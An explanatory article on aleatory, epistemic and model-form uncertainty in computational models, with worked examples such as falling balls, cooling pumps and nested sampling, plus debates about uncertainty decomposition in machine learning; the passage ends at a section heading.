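# Aleatory, epistemic and model-form uncertainty in computational prediction

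## What are the three kinds of uncertainty in a computed prediction?

Engineers and scientists use computer models to predict what they cannot measure, or cannot measure yet, such as how hot a spacecraft's heat shield will get, where a radioactive cloud will drift, or how likely a dam is to fail. Such a prediction can go wrong in three ways. The world may vary by chance, so that no single number would be right every time. This is aleatory uncertainty, from *alea*, the Latin word for a die. The modeller may not know some quantity that the calculation needs, which is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge. Or the equations may leave something out or get it wrong, which is model-form error. Uncertainty quantification is the discipline that tries to put numbers on all three. Engineers, statisticians and climate scientists practise it, but they use partly different terms.

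### The parts of a computational model

A computational model starts from equations that state how the quantities in a system depend on one another. The modeller supplies values for the equations' parameters, which are numbers such as the strength of gravity or the viscosity of a fluid. The modeller also supplies inputs that describe the particular case, such as the shape of an object and its state at the start. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, also include the forces that act on the system from outside and the conditions at its boundaries. Computers can seldom solve such equations exactly, so a program solves them approximately. The quantity of interest is the number that the model was run to predict. The symbol x usually stands for the conditions of the case and θ (theta) for the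 parameters.

The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) gives the example of an aluminium rod hitting an aluminium plate at high speed. The conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy are hardly in doubt. But the analyst assumes that under such pressures the metal flows like a compressible fluid, and neglects its strength and its elastic and plastic deformation. The analyst also uses viscosities and thermodynamic tables, which introduce uncertain parameters, and replaces the continuous metal with a grid of finite cells. With these choices, the program computes a penetration depth of about 0.7 cm. Another analyst could have chosen differently at any stage and computed a different depth.

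A model can also predict one quantity of interest well and another poorly. In an example from the opening chapter of the same US National Academies report, a model may predict the average stress in a structural component with much less uncertainty than the maximum stress. A statement of uncertainty therefore has to specify the quantity it applies to.

### Chance and ignorance

Roy and Oberkampf explain the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty with a factory that makes parts nominally 0.5 m long. No part is exactly that length. If the factory measures a great many of them, it learns how the lengths are distributed, such as what fraction exceeds 0.501 m. It still cannot know how long the next part will be, and further measuring will not help. Only a change in the manufacturing process would alter the spread. The remaining uncertainty about the next part's length is aleatory,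 and a probability distribution describes it completely.

Now suppose the factory has measured only three parts. The lengths vary as before, but nobody knows the distribution well. If it is a bell curve, the true standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) could be anywhere from half to six times the value calculated from the three measurements, at 95% confidence. A thousand measurements would determine it to within about 5%. The uncertainty with three parts is therefore both epistemic and aleatory, and more data will remove only the epistemic part. Roy and Oberkampf represent an epistemic uncertainty as an interval, without claiming that any value inside it is more likely than another. Bayesian statisticians prefer a probability distribution that expresses a degree of belief. Researchers also disagree about whether the distinction between chance and ignorance exists in the world or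 only in the question and the model.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters in practice even when both give the same probability. The National Academies compare two stockpiles of weapons. In the first, the manufacturing process leaves each weapon with an independent 10% chance of being defective. In the second, the design relies on speculative science that nobody can test, and experts judge it 10% likely that the science is wrong, in which case no weapon works. A single weapon from either stockpile has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that two weapons both fail is 1% in the first stockpile and 10% in the second. The chance that a thousand weapons all fail is practically zero in the first stockpile and still 10% in the second.

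### When the equations are wrong

Suppose the quantity of interest is the time a ball dropped from a tower takes to reach the ground. The simplest model includes only gravity and gives a time of √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. For a height of 60 m, the predicted time is 3.50 seconds.

A basketball takes longer, because it has to push through air. The standard formula for drag makes air resistance grow with the square of the speed. For a ball of 0.62 kg with a radius of 12 cm and a drag coefficient of 0.5, it gives a drop time of 4.29 seconds. The gravity-only model is therefore about 0.79 seconds out. The value of g is correct and the arithmetic is exact, so neither can account for the gap. It is model-form error: what remains between the real process and the equations even with the true parameter values and a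 perfect calculation. Written as an identity,

reality(x) = model(x, θ) + δ(x)

The last term, δ(x), is the discrepancy function. It is a function because the error changes with the conditions. For the basketball, it is 0.15 seconds from 20 m, 0.43 seconds from 40 m and 0.79 seconds from 60 m.

Nobody observes reality directly, however. A stopwatch adds an error of its own, so a second line goes with the first:

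observation(x) = reality(x) + measurement noise

Noise, such as timing error, scatters on both sides of the truth and largely averages out over many drops, but the discrepancy from leaving air out of the model means the basketball lands later than predicted every time. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, makes the same point about simulations in general, noting that statisticians often idealise measurement error as a bell curve, but model error tends to have a structure that no bell curve fits.

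The equations come from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), where the model's output is also multiplied by an unknown factor, here set to one. If the real process varies by chance, δ(x) measures how far the model's output is from the average of that process. Kennedy and O'Hagan noted that if the model is wrong, the "true" parameter values no longer give perfect predictions, which makes it unclear in what sense they are true (quoted in UQ4Covid's glossary). Physicists can resolve this for g by measuring it in other ways, but the true value is much less clear for a drag coefficient, which sums up a complicated flow of air in one number. This is one reason δ(x) is hard to estimate from data.

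Model-form error is the gap, and model-form uncertainty is not knowing how large the gap is or in which direction it lies. There is little of this uncertainty with the basketball because a better formula is available. Usually, though, the modeller is already using the best equations available, or the best that the computer can handle.

### Numerical error, verification and validation

A program can also solve the right equations inaccurately. Suppose it computes the ball's fall in steps of a tenth of a second and uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. For the 60 m drop without air, it will give about 3.55 seconds, while the exact solution is 3.50. The difference is numerical error, and steps of a hundredth of a second nearly eliminate it. The finer steps bring the result closer to the exact solution of the gravity-only equation, but no closer to the basketball's fall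 time of 4.29 seconds.

Besides steps and grids that are too coarse, Roy and Oberkampf attribute numerical error to iterative calculations that stop early, rounding, and programming mistakes. They object to colleagues who treat such errors as random and add up their variances. In their view, numerical error is like the error of a badly adjusted instrument, which is off in the same direction each time.

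In large models, numerical error and model-form error can be hard to distinguish. Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, give the example of climate models, whose grid cells are typically 100 to 300 km wide. Clouds are too small for such a grid, so modellers approximate their effect with a formula in each cell. The coarse grid is a numerical limitation, but the formula may also misrepresent the physics. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which deals with nuclear reactor codes, counts numerical error as part of model uncertainty because the two are generally hard to separate. Separating them is still useful where possible, because reducing numerical error takes more computing, while reducing model-form error takes better equations.

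Three kinds of checking go with these errors, and two of them share a name.

*Numerical verification* checks whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. The National Academies divide it into code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program, and solution verification, which estimates how far the computed quantity of interest is from its exact value. Verification is easy for the falling ball because the formula √(2h/g) gives the exact answer. Most models have no such formula, and passing tests cannot prove that a large program is free of errors.

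*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property. For example, we can prove that without air resistance, and for any g between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, a ball dropped from 60 m or less lands within 3.9 seconds. The slowest case is a 60 m drop with g at 8, which takes √(2 × 60 / 8), or about 3.87 seconds. The theorem is correct and covers every plausible value of g, but the basketball is still in the air at 3.9 seconds because air resistance slows it.

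*Validation* compares the model's predictions with measurements of the real system. It is the only one of the three that can reveal such a failure, and only if somebody tests the right case. In the Academies' version of the ball drop, the modeller first calibrates the model by adjusting g until the output fits the times measured for a bowling ball dropped from heights of 10 to 50 m. The gravity-only model then passes a validation test at 60 m, because air delays the 6.5 kg ball by only about 0.06 seconds over that distance, which is less than the 0.1-second standard deviation of the timing errors. When the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) applies the same calibrated model to a basketball and a baseball, the predictions fail.

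The council concludes that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for which quantity of interest, to what accuracy and under what conditions. A model's validation domain is the set of conditions where it has been tested, and its application domain is the set where somebody will rely on it. The bowling ball and the basketball show that the two domains can differ greatly even when the tower is the same.

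### A standard list of sources

Kennedy and O'Hagan divided uncertainty more finely, into six sources, and many later authors have used or adapted their list. The table compares these sources with the three kinds.

| Source | Meaning | Kind | With the falling ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | A fixed number in the model has an unknown value | Epistemic | The value of g before calibration |
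| Parametric variability | An input varies from case to case, and the modeller leaves it open | Aleatory | The slight push that a hand gives on release |
| Residual variability | Outcomes differ although all the conditions in the model stay the same | Aleatory | Gusts of wind |
| Model inadequacy | The discrepancy δ(x) | Model-form | The missing air resistance |
| Observation error | Measurements differ from the true value | Outside the three; it enters through calibration and validation | The timing error of 0.1 seconds |
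| Code uncertainty | Nobody has yet run the program at the settings in question | Epistemic | The computed time from 37 m, after runs for 20 and 40 m only |

Residual variability can come from real randomness or, according to the National Academies, from hidden variables missing from the model. If a modeller measured the wind and included it in the equations, for example, the gusts would become an input instead of a source of residual variability. Observation error can be systematic as well as random, as when a stopwatch runs slow. Running the program would remove code uncertainty, but some models take hours or weeks per run. Modellers then fit a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs and have to allow for its errors.

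### Why model-form uncertainty needs its own treatment

Many engineers classify model-form uncertainty as epistemic, and Roy and Oberkampf do so explicitly. This fits the definitions, because the missing air is not random and better theory would put it into the equations. However, the usual ways of reducing and calculating epistemic uncertainty do not work well on model-form uncertainty.

More data of the same sort will not necessarily reduce model-form uncertainty. Another thousand drops of the bowling ball would narrow the range for g, but the equation would still omit air resistance. A missing term also has no range of values to try, whereas a modeller can run the program for many plausible values of an unknown parameter and see how much the answer moves. The National Research Council describes a 2005 climate study that did this with 2,578 runs, varying the starting conditions and six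 parameters for clouds and precipitation. The usual settings gave 3.4 degrees of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and the runs showed a considerable spread around that figure. Because every run used the same underlying model, the spread does not account for physics that the model lacks or has wrong. The council names that as a separate problem, which modellers might approach by comparing different climate models.

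A modeller can sometimes turn part of the model-form uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. For example, adding a drag term to the falling-ball model replaces the unknown effect of air with an unknown coefficient, which ranges from 0.2 to 2.0 in the council's example. Some model-form uncertainty remains because the formula uses one coefficient for every ball at every speed, whereas experience suggests that friction depends on both the ball's speed and the smoothness of its surface. In 2012 the council judged methods for expressing model-form error to be "in their infancy" compared with those for parameters. Smyl's review shows that researchers have since developed many more, but it also warns that data can only partly separate the effects of structure, parameters and numerical error.

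The most serious difficulty is that δ(x) depends on the conditions. Measurements reveal the discrepancy only where they were made, and the National Research Council cautions that a correction based on them can be considered accurate only near those conditions. In the council's example, balls can be dropped from a tower at heights up to 60 m, but the prediction needed is for 100 m. By the drag formula, the basketball's delay grows from 0.79 seconds at 60 m to 1.70 seconds at 100 m.

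## Is the line between chance and ignorance in the world or in the model?

In the factory that makes parts nominally 0.5 m long, the length of the next part is a matter of chance. Suppose the factory has now made that part and nobody has measured it yet. If 3% of all parts exceed 0.501 m, the probability that this one does is still 3%. But the part now has a definite length, which anyone with a caliper could measure. The uncertainty about the length of any part is aleatory, while the uncertainty about the length of this part is epistemic, although the probability is the same.

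### A label that depends on the modeller

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they concluded that the label is ultimately a subjective choice. The label shows other people which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce, and it can change during a project if somebody thinks of a new way to gather information.

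The rule is harder to apply to earthquakes. A US committee on seismic hazard had advised analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty rigorously, and an expert panel examined that advice in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Suppose two analysts assess the same site in the eastern United States. The first treats earthquakes as occurring randomly at a steady average rate across the region, so most of the uncertainty is aleatory. The second models individual faults, whose number, position, orientation and stress are unknown, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. Because geologists know so little about these faults, both analysts arrive at about the same total uncertainty and the same average hazard.

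Their reports will still look different. Hazard studies usually show the epistemic part as a family of curves, with a median and percentiles, and these curves shift with the choice of model. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. The committee had conceded that the division was "somewhat arbitrary".

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a program that sorts points into two classes using a single measurement. The classes overlap, so the aleatory uncertainty is high. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, and the aleatory uncertainty falls. But the epistemic uncertainty rises, because the same data now leave more of the space empty.

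### The case for chance as a physical fact

Many engineers hold that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic is a matter of fact, not choice. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, regard aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. The wind on a building varies whether or not anybody studies it, while the engineer's statistics about the wind improve with more records. They write that "we are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a similar emerging consensus among engineers, who want results that refer to an objective, measurable reality. These engineers calculate variability with ordinary probability theory, but hold that ignorance may need another method. *The role of epistemic uncertainty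 in risk analysis* adds that the prominence of probability theory has blurred a distinction that existed when the theory began.

Chance seems to be at least partly in the world. Two inspectors who measure the same thousand parts will find the same spread of lengths, however much each of them knew beforehand. Radioactive decay is a stronger example, because on the usual reading of quantum mechanics no additional information would tell us when a given atom will decay. Outside the quantum domain, though, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, consider irreducible uncertainty more a matter of practicality than of principle.

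The spread also depends on which population of parts we choose. Suppose the factory has three machines, each of which cuts to a slightly different length. The spread over all parts is a physical fact, and so is the smaller spread over the parts from one machine. An inspector who learns which machine made a part can use the smaller spread, so some of what looked like chance was ignorance about the machine. Physical variability is real, but how much of it counts as chance in a calculation depends on which differences the model includes.

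Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that structural engineers, too, still debate what a probability of failure means after more than 50 years of use. Some read it as the average number of failures one could observe in a group of similar structures, and others as a degree of belief that reflects the decision-maker's information.

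### Two pumps

Whether uncertainty is called chance or ignorance makes no difference to a bet on a single event. In the National Academies panel's example, the uncertainty about a coin flip is all chance before the flip and all ignorance afterward, while the result is still hidden. The amount of uncertainty is the same, and a rational person would bet the same way both times.

Labelling a probability as chance or ignorance can matter a great deal when there are two events, as it did for the two stockpiles of weapons. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps but needs only one, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing when needed. If the failures are due to chance and independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Suppose instead that 0.01 is the probability the engineers give to a flaw in the pumps' shared design, which would make both fail, and that both will work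 otherwise. The probability that both fail is then 0.01, a hundred times higher, and the second pump adds no protection.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Let p be the failure probability of this type of pump, which the engineers do not know exactly, and suppose that for any given p the two pumps fail independently. Then

P(both fail) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

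where the average and the variance are taken over the values that the engineers consider possible. If they are sure that p is 0.01, the variance is zero and the answer is 0.0001. If p is either 0 or 1, with a 1% chance of being 1, the variance is 0.0099 and the answer is 0.01. Suppose the engineers think that p is 0.1 with probability 1/11 and 0.001 otherwise. The average is still 0.01, but both pumps fail with probability 0.00091, about nine times the figure for independent chance.

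Epistemic uncertainties can make otherwise random events depend on one another, and an analyst who treats these uncertainties as separate chances may overlook that dependence. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered it more important than the labels' use in planning research. Including the shared unknown in the calculation prevents the error. An analyst who writes the design flaw into the model will get 0.01 whether they call the uncertainty aleatory or epistemic.

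### Does relabelling change a decision?

Unwin and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this on a weld in a nuclear reactor. Corrosion under stress can crack such welds, and they predicted the pressure at which the weld would rupture after 60 years of operation. The inputs included the stress left over from welding, the strength of the metal and several constants in the equations for crack growth. In seven cases, they kept the probability distributions of these inputs the same and changed only which inputs they labelled aleatory and which epistemic. In an eighth case, they treated the distributions of two aleatory inputs as uncertain.

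For each case, the program drew 3,000 sets of epistemic inputs and, for each set, 3,000 sets of aleatory inputs, producing nine million rupture pressures. The pooled results were virtually identical from case to case. A decision-maker who looks only at the overall distribution can therefore ignore whether inputs are labelled aleatory or epistemic.

A more cautious decision-maker might average the rupture pressure over the aleatory inputs, then find the level that this average has a 95% probability of exceeding, given the epistemic uncertainty. That level differed by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the model's assumed operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. This is because averaging smooths out whatever the modeller has labelled aleatory. Labelling the stress from welding aleatory largely removes its effect from each average, whereas labelling it epistemic spreads the averages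 out and lowers the level they exceed with 95% probability. The researchers concluded that keeping the distinction in such a model will require more consistent and defensible grounds for assigning the labels.

This result came from one weld and a simplified model, but the earthquake panel had found the same weakness in percentile curves. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) also uses simple examples to show that labelling and separating the two kinds of uncertainty can lead people to misread the confidence bounds on a probability.

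Pooling aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also causes problems. Li and colleagues complain that many authors still mix the two in their calculations. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.002673. This calculation treats all four numbers as known exactly. If the average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 0.010, and if it were 55, about 0.0006. An engineer who thought these two values equally likely would get an overall probability of 0.0054, twice the original figure. That single probability still wouldn't show that a few more strength tests could move the estimate a long way in either direction.

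Whether the distinction between chance and ignorance matters depends on what a building's owner can still do. The National Academies panel advised that if the estimated average hazard is unlikely to change during the life of a project, decisions should rest on that average alone. If new research may change the estimate, the possible changes matter too. A later rise could put a finished building over a regulatory limit and force an expensive retrofit, while a fall would save the owner little. The owner may therefore benefit from building more strongly at the outset.

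Li and colleagues deal only with uncertainty about the distributions of strength and load in their guide. They also mention epistemic uncertainty about the rule that the structure fails when load exceeds strength, but they set it aside.

### How machine learning splits predictive uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", have tried to compute the aleatory and epistemic parts of uncertainty automatically for every prediction. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate while having too little data to be sure of it. Researchers want to tell these cases apart because more data would help only in the second.

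The usual tool for numerical predictions is the law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability:

Var(Y | x) = E_θ[Var(Y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ])

Here Y is the outcome, x is the input and θ stands for the model's uncertain parameters. The first term is the variance that each version of the model predicts, averaged over the plausible parameters, and researchers treat it as the aleatory part. The second term is the variance of the versions' mean predictions, or how much they disagree, and researchers treat it as the epistemic part. A common way to get several versions is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

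For a yes-or-no outcome such as rain, a network that gives probability p has variance p(1 − p). If ten networks all give 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, and all of it is aleatory. If five give 0 and five give 1, the total is again 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. By the same formula, the variance for a single pump is 0.0099 in both versions of the pump example, and it is entirely aleatory when failures are independent chance and entirely epistemic when they come from a shared flaw.

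The theorem is beyond dispute. What researchers dispute is whether its two terms measure chance and ignorance.

### Conflicting definitions and linked estimates

Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is when five networks give 0 and five give 1. Under the variance formula, it is the greatest possible. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. According to ICLR Blogposts, their axioms make it close to zero here because only two candidates are left. A third group looks at how much training data lay near the input, which can't be determined from the predictions alone.

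Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many things. "Aleatoric" can refer to the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and these can all differ. The standard formulas, which often use entropy (another measure of spread) instead of variance, only estimate the effect of unlimited data, and the estimates can be far off. In very simple test problems, where unlimited data was certain to reveal the truth, the standard epistemic measure poorly predicted how much the uncertainty would eventually fall.

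Their alternative begins with a decision and a loss function, which states how serious each error is. Uncertainty is then the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance. The reducible part is the amount by which more data would lower the expected loss on average. To calculate it, the modeller has to specify how the model learns and how the data will be collected. This puts Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's rule in mathematical form, since the definition now explicitly includes what the modeller could find out.

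A second criticism is that the aleatory and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods, and according to ICLR Blogposts the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve. (At 1, both estimates would put all inputs in the same order.) The aleatory estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the epistemic estimates are meant to do.

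Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some of the link between the aleatory and epistemic parts comes from the arithmetic of the entropy version. Suppose five networks classify an image and each is completely certain. If they disagree at all, the smallest possible disagreement is one against four. A smaller disagreement requires at least one network to divide its probability between two classes, and the formula counts that division as aleatory. With N networks, the two parts constrain each other whenever the aleatory part is at most log(2)/N, which is about 0.14 for five networks. An even choice between two classes scores 0.69 on the same scale. When the networks are very confident, the aleatory part has to be the larger of the two.

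The researchers then trained networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on two standard image datasets. As the networks grew, both estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Larger ensembles raised the share again. The share therefore depends partly on how confident the networks are and how many are in the ensemble, as well as on what they have yet to learn.

Estimates of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty need not be correlated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) presents a model with separate mechanisms for the two. Its epistemic estimate tracked the model's mistakes, and its aleatory estimate tracked disagreement among human annotators wherever the data recorded it. Checking the aleatory estimate required that record of disagreement, which many data sets lack. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio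 and Brown, 2026) also cites Sale and colleagues, who defend the distinction itself as sound and attribute the alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

### When every version of the model is wrong

The third criticism, which concerns model-form error, would still apply with a better formula. The law of total variance describes the spread among versions of one model, as the 2,578 climate runs did, and that spread cannot reveal what all the versions leave out.

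Suppose the gravity-only model of the basketball's 60 m fall, with g fixed at its true value, estimates its noise from the observed times. The stopwatch contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and air resistance makes every drop last 0.79 seconds longer than predicted. The typical error around the prediction is therefore √(0.1² + 0.79²), or about 0.80 seconds. Because the model has no term for air resistance, it treats all of this error as random scatter, which the formula counts as aleatory. Every such model would predict the same average fall time, so the epistemic part would be zero. Yet nearly all of the error comes from air resistance, which the modeller could learn about and add to the equations.

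In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show that neural networks behave in this way. They generated data from a known curve that was intricate and almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble missed the shape on the left, and its estimates there were far too high for aleatory uncertainty and very low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. Even networks flexible enough to represent the curve can miss it because of regularisation, the standard practice of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely.

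They also found that ensembles underestimate how much predictions can disagree, because the members are all trained on the same data and cannot show how the predictions would change with a different sample. The researchers drew 20 separate data sets and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions varied more than the ensemble had indicated, and every other method they tried also gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound in safety-critical work, and checking for systematic error separately, with data held back from training or with expert knowledge.

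*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such estimates can be trusted locally if the model is "epistemically calibrated". But it measures bias against fixed predictions of the model, while Jiménez and colleagues measure it against the true probabilities. It also includes a theorem that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions cannot encode bias, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

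The question is hard to answer partly because different fields use the word "model" differently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the usage of physicists and machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually mean the trained function or the class of functions it belongs to. They know little about the process that produced a collection of photographs or sentences, so by epistemic uncertainty they usually mean uncertainty about the parameters after training. Researchers disagree about whether the error due to the choice of class is aleatory or epistemic, because more training data would not remove it but a better class would.

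Alamri and colleagues give this error a separate term. They start from the expected loss when the model's predictions generate the outcomes and the true probabilities serve as the forecast. This loss divides into three terms: the disagreement among versions of the model, their average spread, and a "grounding" term for the discrepancy between the model and reality. Computing the first two requires only the model's predictions, but the grounding term generally requires the true probabilities, which are unknown.

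## How is the total uncertainty of a prediction worked out?

An engineer who has to say whether a system will stay within its limits needs one statement of uncertainty that covers chance, ignorance and faulty equations together. Roy and Oberkampf first run the model many times to find out how chance and ignorance in the inputs affect the quantity of interest, then widen the result to allow for numerical error and model-form error. The first stage mostly requires computing time, although there has been a long dispute about how to represent ignorance mathematically. Allowing for model-form error is harder because it usually means estimating how wrong the equations are under conditions where nobody has tested them.

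### Nested sampling and probability boxes

When chance is the only source of uncertainty, engineers commonly use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each varying input from that input's probability distribution, runs the model and records the result. After many runs, it plots the fraction of results at or below each value. This cumulative distribution curve climbs from 0 to 1, and its height at any value is the probability of a result at or below that value.

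An input with one fixed but unknown value does not fit this procedure so easily. If the engineer knows only an interval for it, there are no probabilities to sample from. Roy and Oberkampf therefore use nested sampling, which handles the two kinds of input in separate loops:

1. The outer loop picks a value for each unknown quantity from its interval.
2. The inner loop holds these values fixed, draws the varying inputs many times and runs the model each time. This produces one distribution curve.
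3. The outer loop picks new values, and the inner loop produces another curve.
4. When there are enough curves, the outermost ones at each point form a pair of boundaries, called a probability box or p-box.

Suppose the engineers know only that the average strength of Li and colleagues' structure lies between 45 and 55 units. The quantity of interest is the margin, strength minus load, and the structure fails when the margin is below zero. The curves for 45 and 55 form the boundaries of the box, and at a margin of zero they give failure probabilities of 0.010 and 0.0006. The box gives no reason to prefer one probability in that range to another.

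The box also gives the range of possible margins at a fixed probability. The structure has a 95% chance of exceeding a margin of 7.3 units if the average strength is 45, and 17.3 units if it is 55. The two boundaries slope because of chance variation, and there is a gap between them because the average strength is not known exactly. An engineer who has to guarantee a limit uses the less favourable boundary.

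Nested sampling can take a great many runs. Roy and Oberkampf recommend trying at least three values of each unknown quantity, in every combination. With five unknowns, that makes at least 243 outer samples, and with 100 inner samples each, at least 24,300 runs. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes a simulated crash test for which the double loop needed too much computation, and compares two methods that need fewer runs. One used only the ends of the intervals and took 2,000 runs, while the paper's own method took 200 and gave nearly the same box. Using only the ends is safe if the result always rises or always falls as the unknown quantity increases, but it can miss an extreme in the middle.

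The order of the loops also matters, as Roy and Balch (2012) show in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*. In one of their examples, X varies by chance, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, Y is an unknown between 0 and 1, and the quantity of interest is (X + Y − 1)². With Y in the outer loop, the probability of a result no greater than 0.25 lies between 0.5 and 1. With X in the outer loop, the computer draws X first and then finds the smallest and largest results that any Y could give. The probability then lies between 0 and 1, because Y can change with X. For example, if Y were 1 whenever X exceeded 0.5, and 0 otherwise, the result would practically never be 0.25 or less.

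Roy and Balch put the unknown quantity in the outer loop when it is a constant, such as the fixed bias of an instrument, or when it is independent of the varying inputs. They put it in the inner loop when nobody knows how it is related to those inputs.

### What goes wrong when ignorance becomes a probability

Many analysts avoid the second loop by giving each unknown quantity a probability distribution, usually a uniform one, which makes all values in the interval equally likely. Suppose A and B are known only to lie between 0 and 1, so their sum could be anything from 0 to 2. If the analyst gives both a uniform distribution and treats them as independent, the probability of a sum above 1.8 is only 0.02. (In the unit square of possible values, the sums above 1.8 fill a corner triangle of area 0.2 × 0.2 / 2.) The 0.02 comes entirely from the analyst's two assumptions. If A and B are in fact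 both fixed at 0.95, the sum is always above 1.8.

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking an online list of risk analysts a similar question. They had to characterise the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic answer, in most cases obtained by sampling from uniform distributions, which makes products near the middle look much more likely than those near the ends.

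The same mistake can go unnoticed in a calculation that includes real chance. In another of Ferson's examples, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B varies by chance with a median of 5. A uniform distribution for A gives the product about a 15% chance of being below 1. If A is 0.2, however, the product is below 1 whenever B is below its median, which is half the time. Roy and Balch found a smaller effect in a simulated supersonic nozzle whose effective exit radius was unknown. With a uniform distribution for the radius, the nozzle had a 95% chance of producing at least 2,688.8 newtons of thrust. With an interval, they could guarantee only 2,647.6 newtons.

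The assumption that inputs are independent can be wrong even when the distribution of every input is known. For the two cooling pumps, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.01 if nobody knows how the failures are related. Ferson multiplies two varying quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asks how often the product exceeds 14. The answer is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 25% if nothing is assumed about how they depend on each other. Trying every correlation between −1 and +1 will not generally cover the whole range, because correlation describes only one kind of dependence.

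Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, complains that many analyses with probability boxes also assume independence, and that few people question this assumption. Iskandar's method divides each input's probability into slices and finds the lowest and highest result for every combination of slices. It then searches for ways to share probability among the combinations that make the final answer as small and as large as possible, while keeping each slice's total fixed. In a worked risk model, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence between inputs gave narrower ranges.

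Satellite operators face this problem in practice. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, analysts estimate their paths from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. The uncertainty comes from the estimates, not from random movement of the satellites, but the usual calculation spreads a bell curve over the possible distances between them. Worse tracking widens the curve. Beyond a certain point, a wider curve has less of its area over the small region where the satellites would touch, so poorer data produce a lower probability of collision.

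In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017), Balch, Martin and Ferson calculate how misleading a low collision probability can be when the data are poor. If the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that they will miss, even if they are heading straight for each other. Ratios above ten are normal. The low probability would make sense if the uncertainty came from the satellites' actual movement, since a faulty thruster that pushed one of them hard in a random direction would probably prevent the collision. But poor data don't change the satellites' paths, so they don't make a collision any less likely.

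Balch and colleagues also prove that almost any probability distribution an analyst infers from data about a fixed quantity will nearly always give high probability to some false statements. The proof takes a region around the true value so small that the distribution gives it hardly any probability. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, but it receives nearly all the probability. When two satellites are going to collide, the small region represents the collision, and the false statement is that they will miss each other. Many such false statements are of no practical interest, and the researchers accept that analysts have to check case by case.

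### The case for using probabilities anyway

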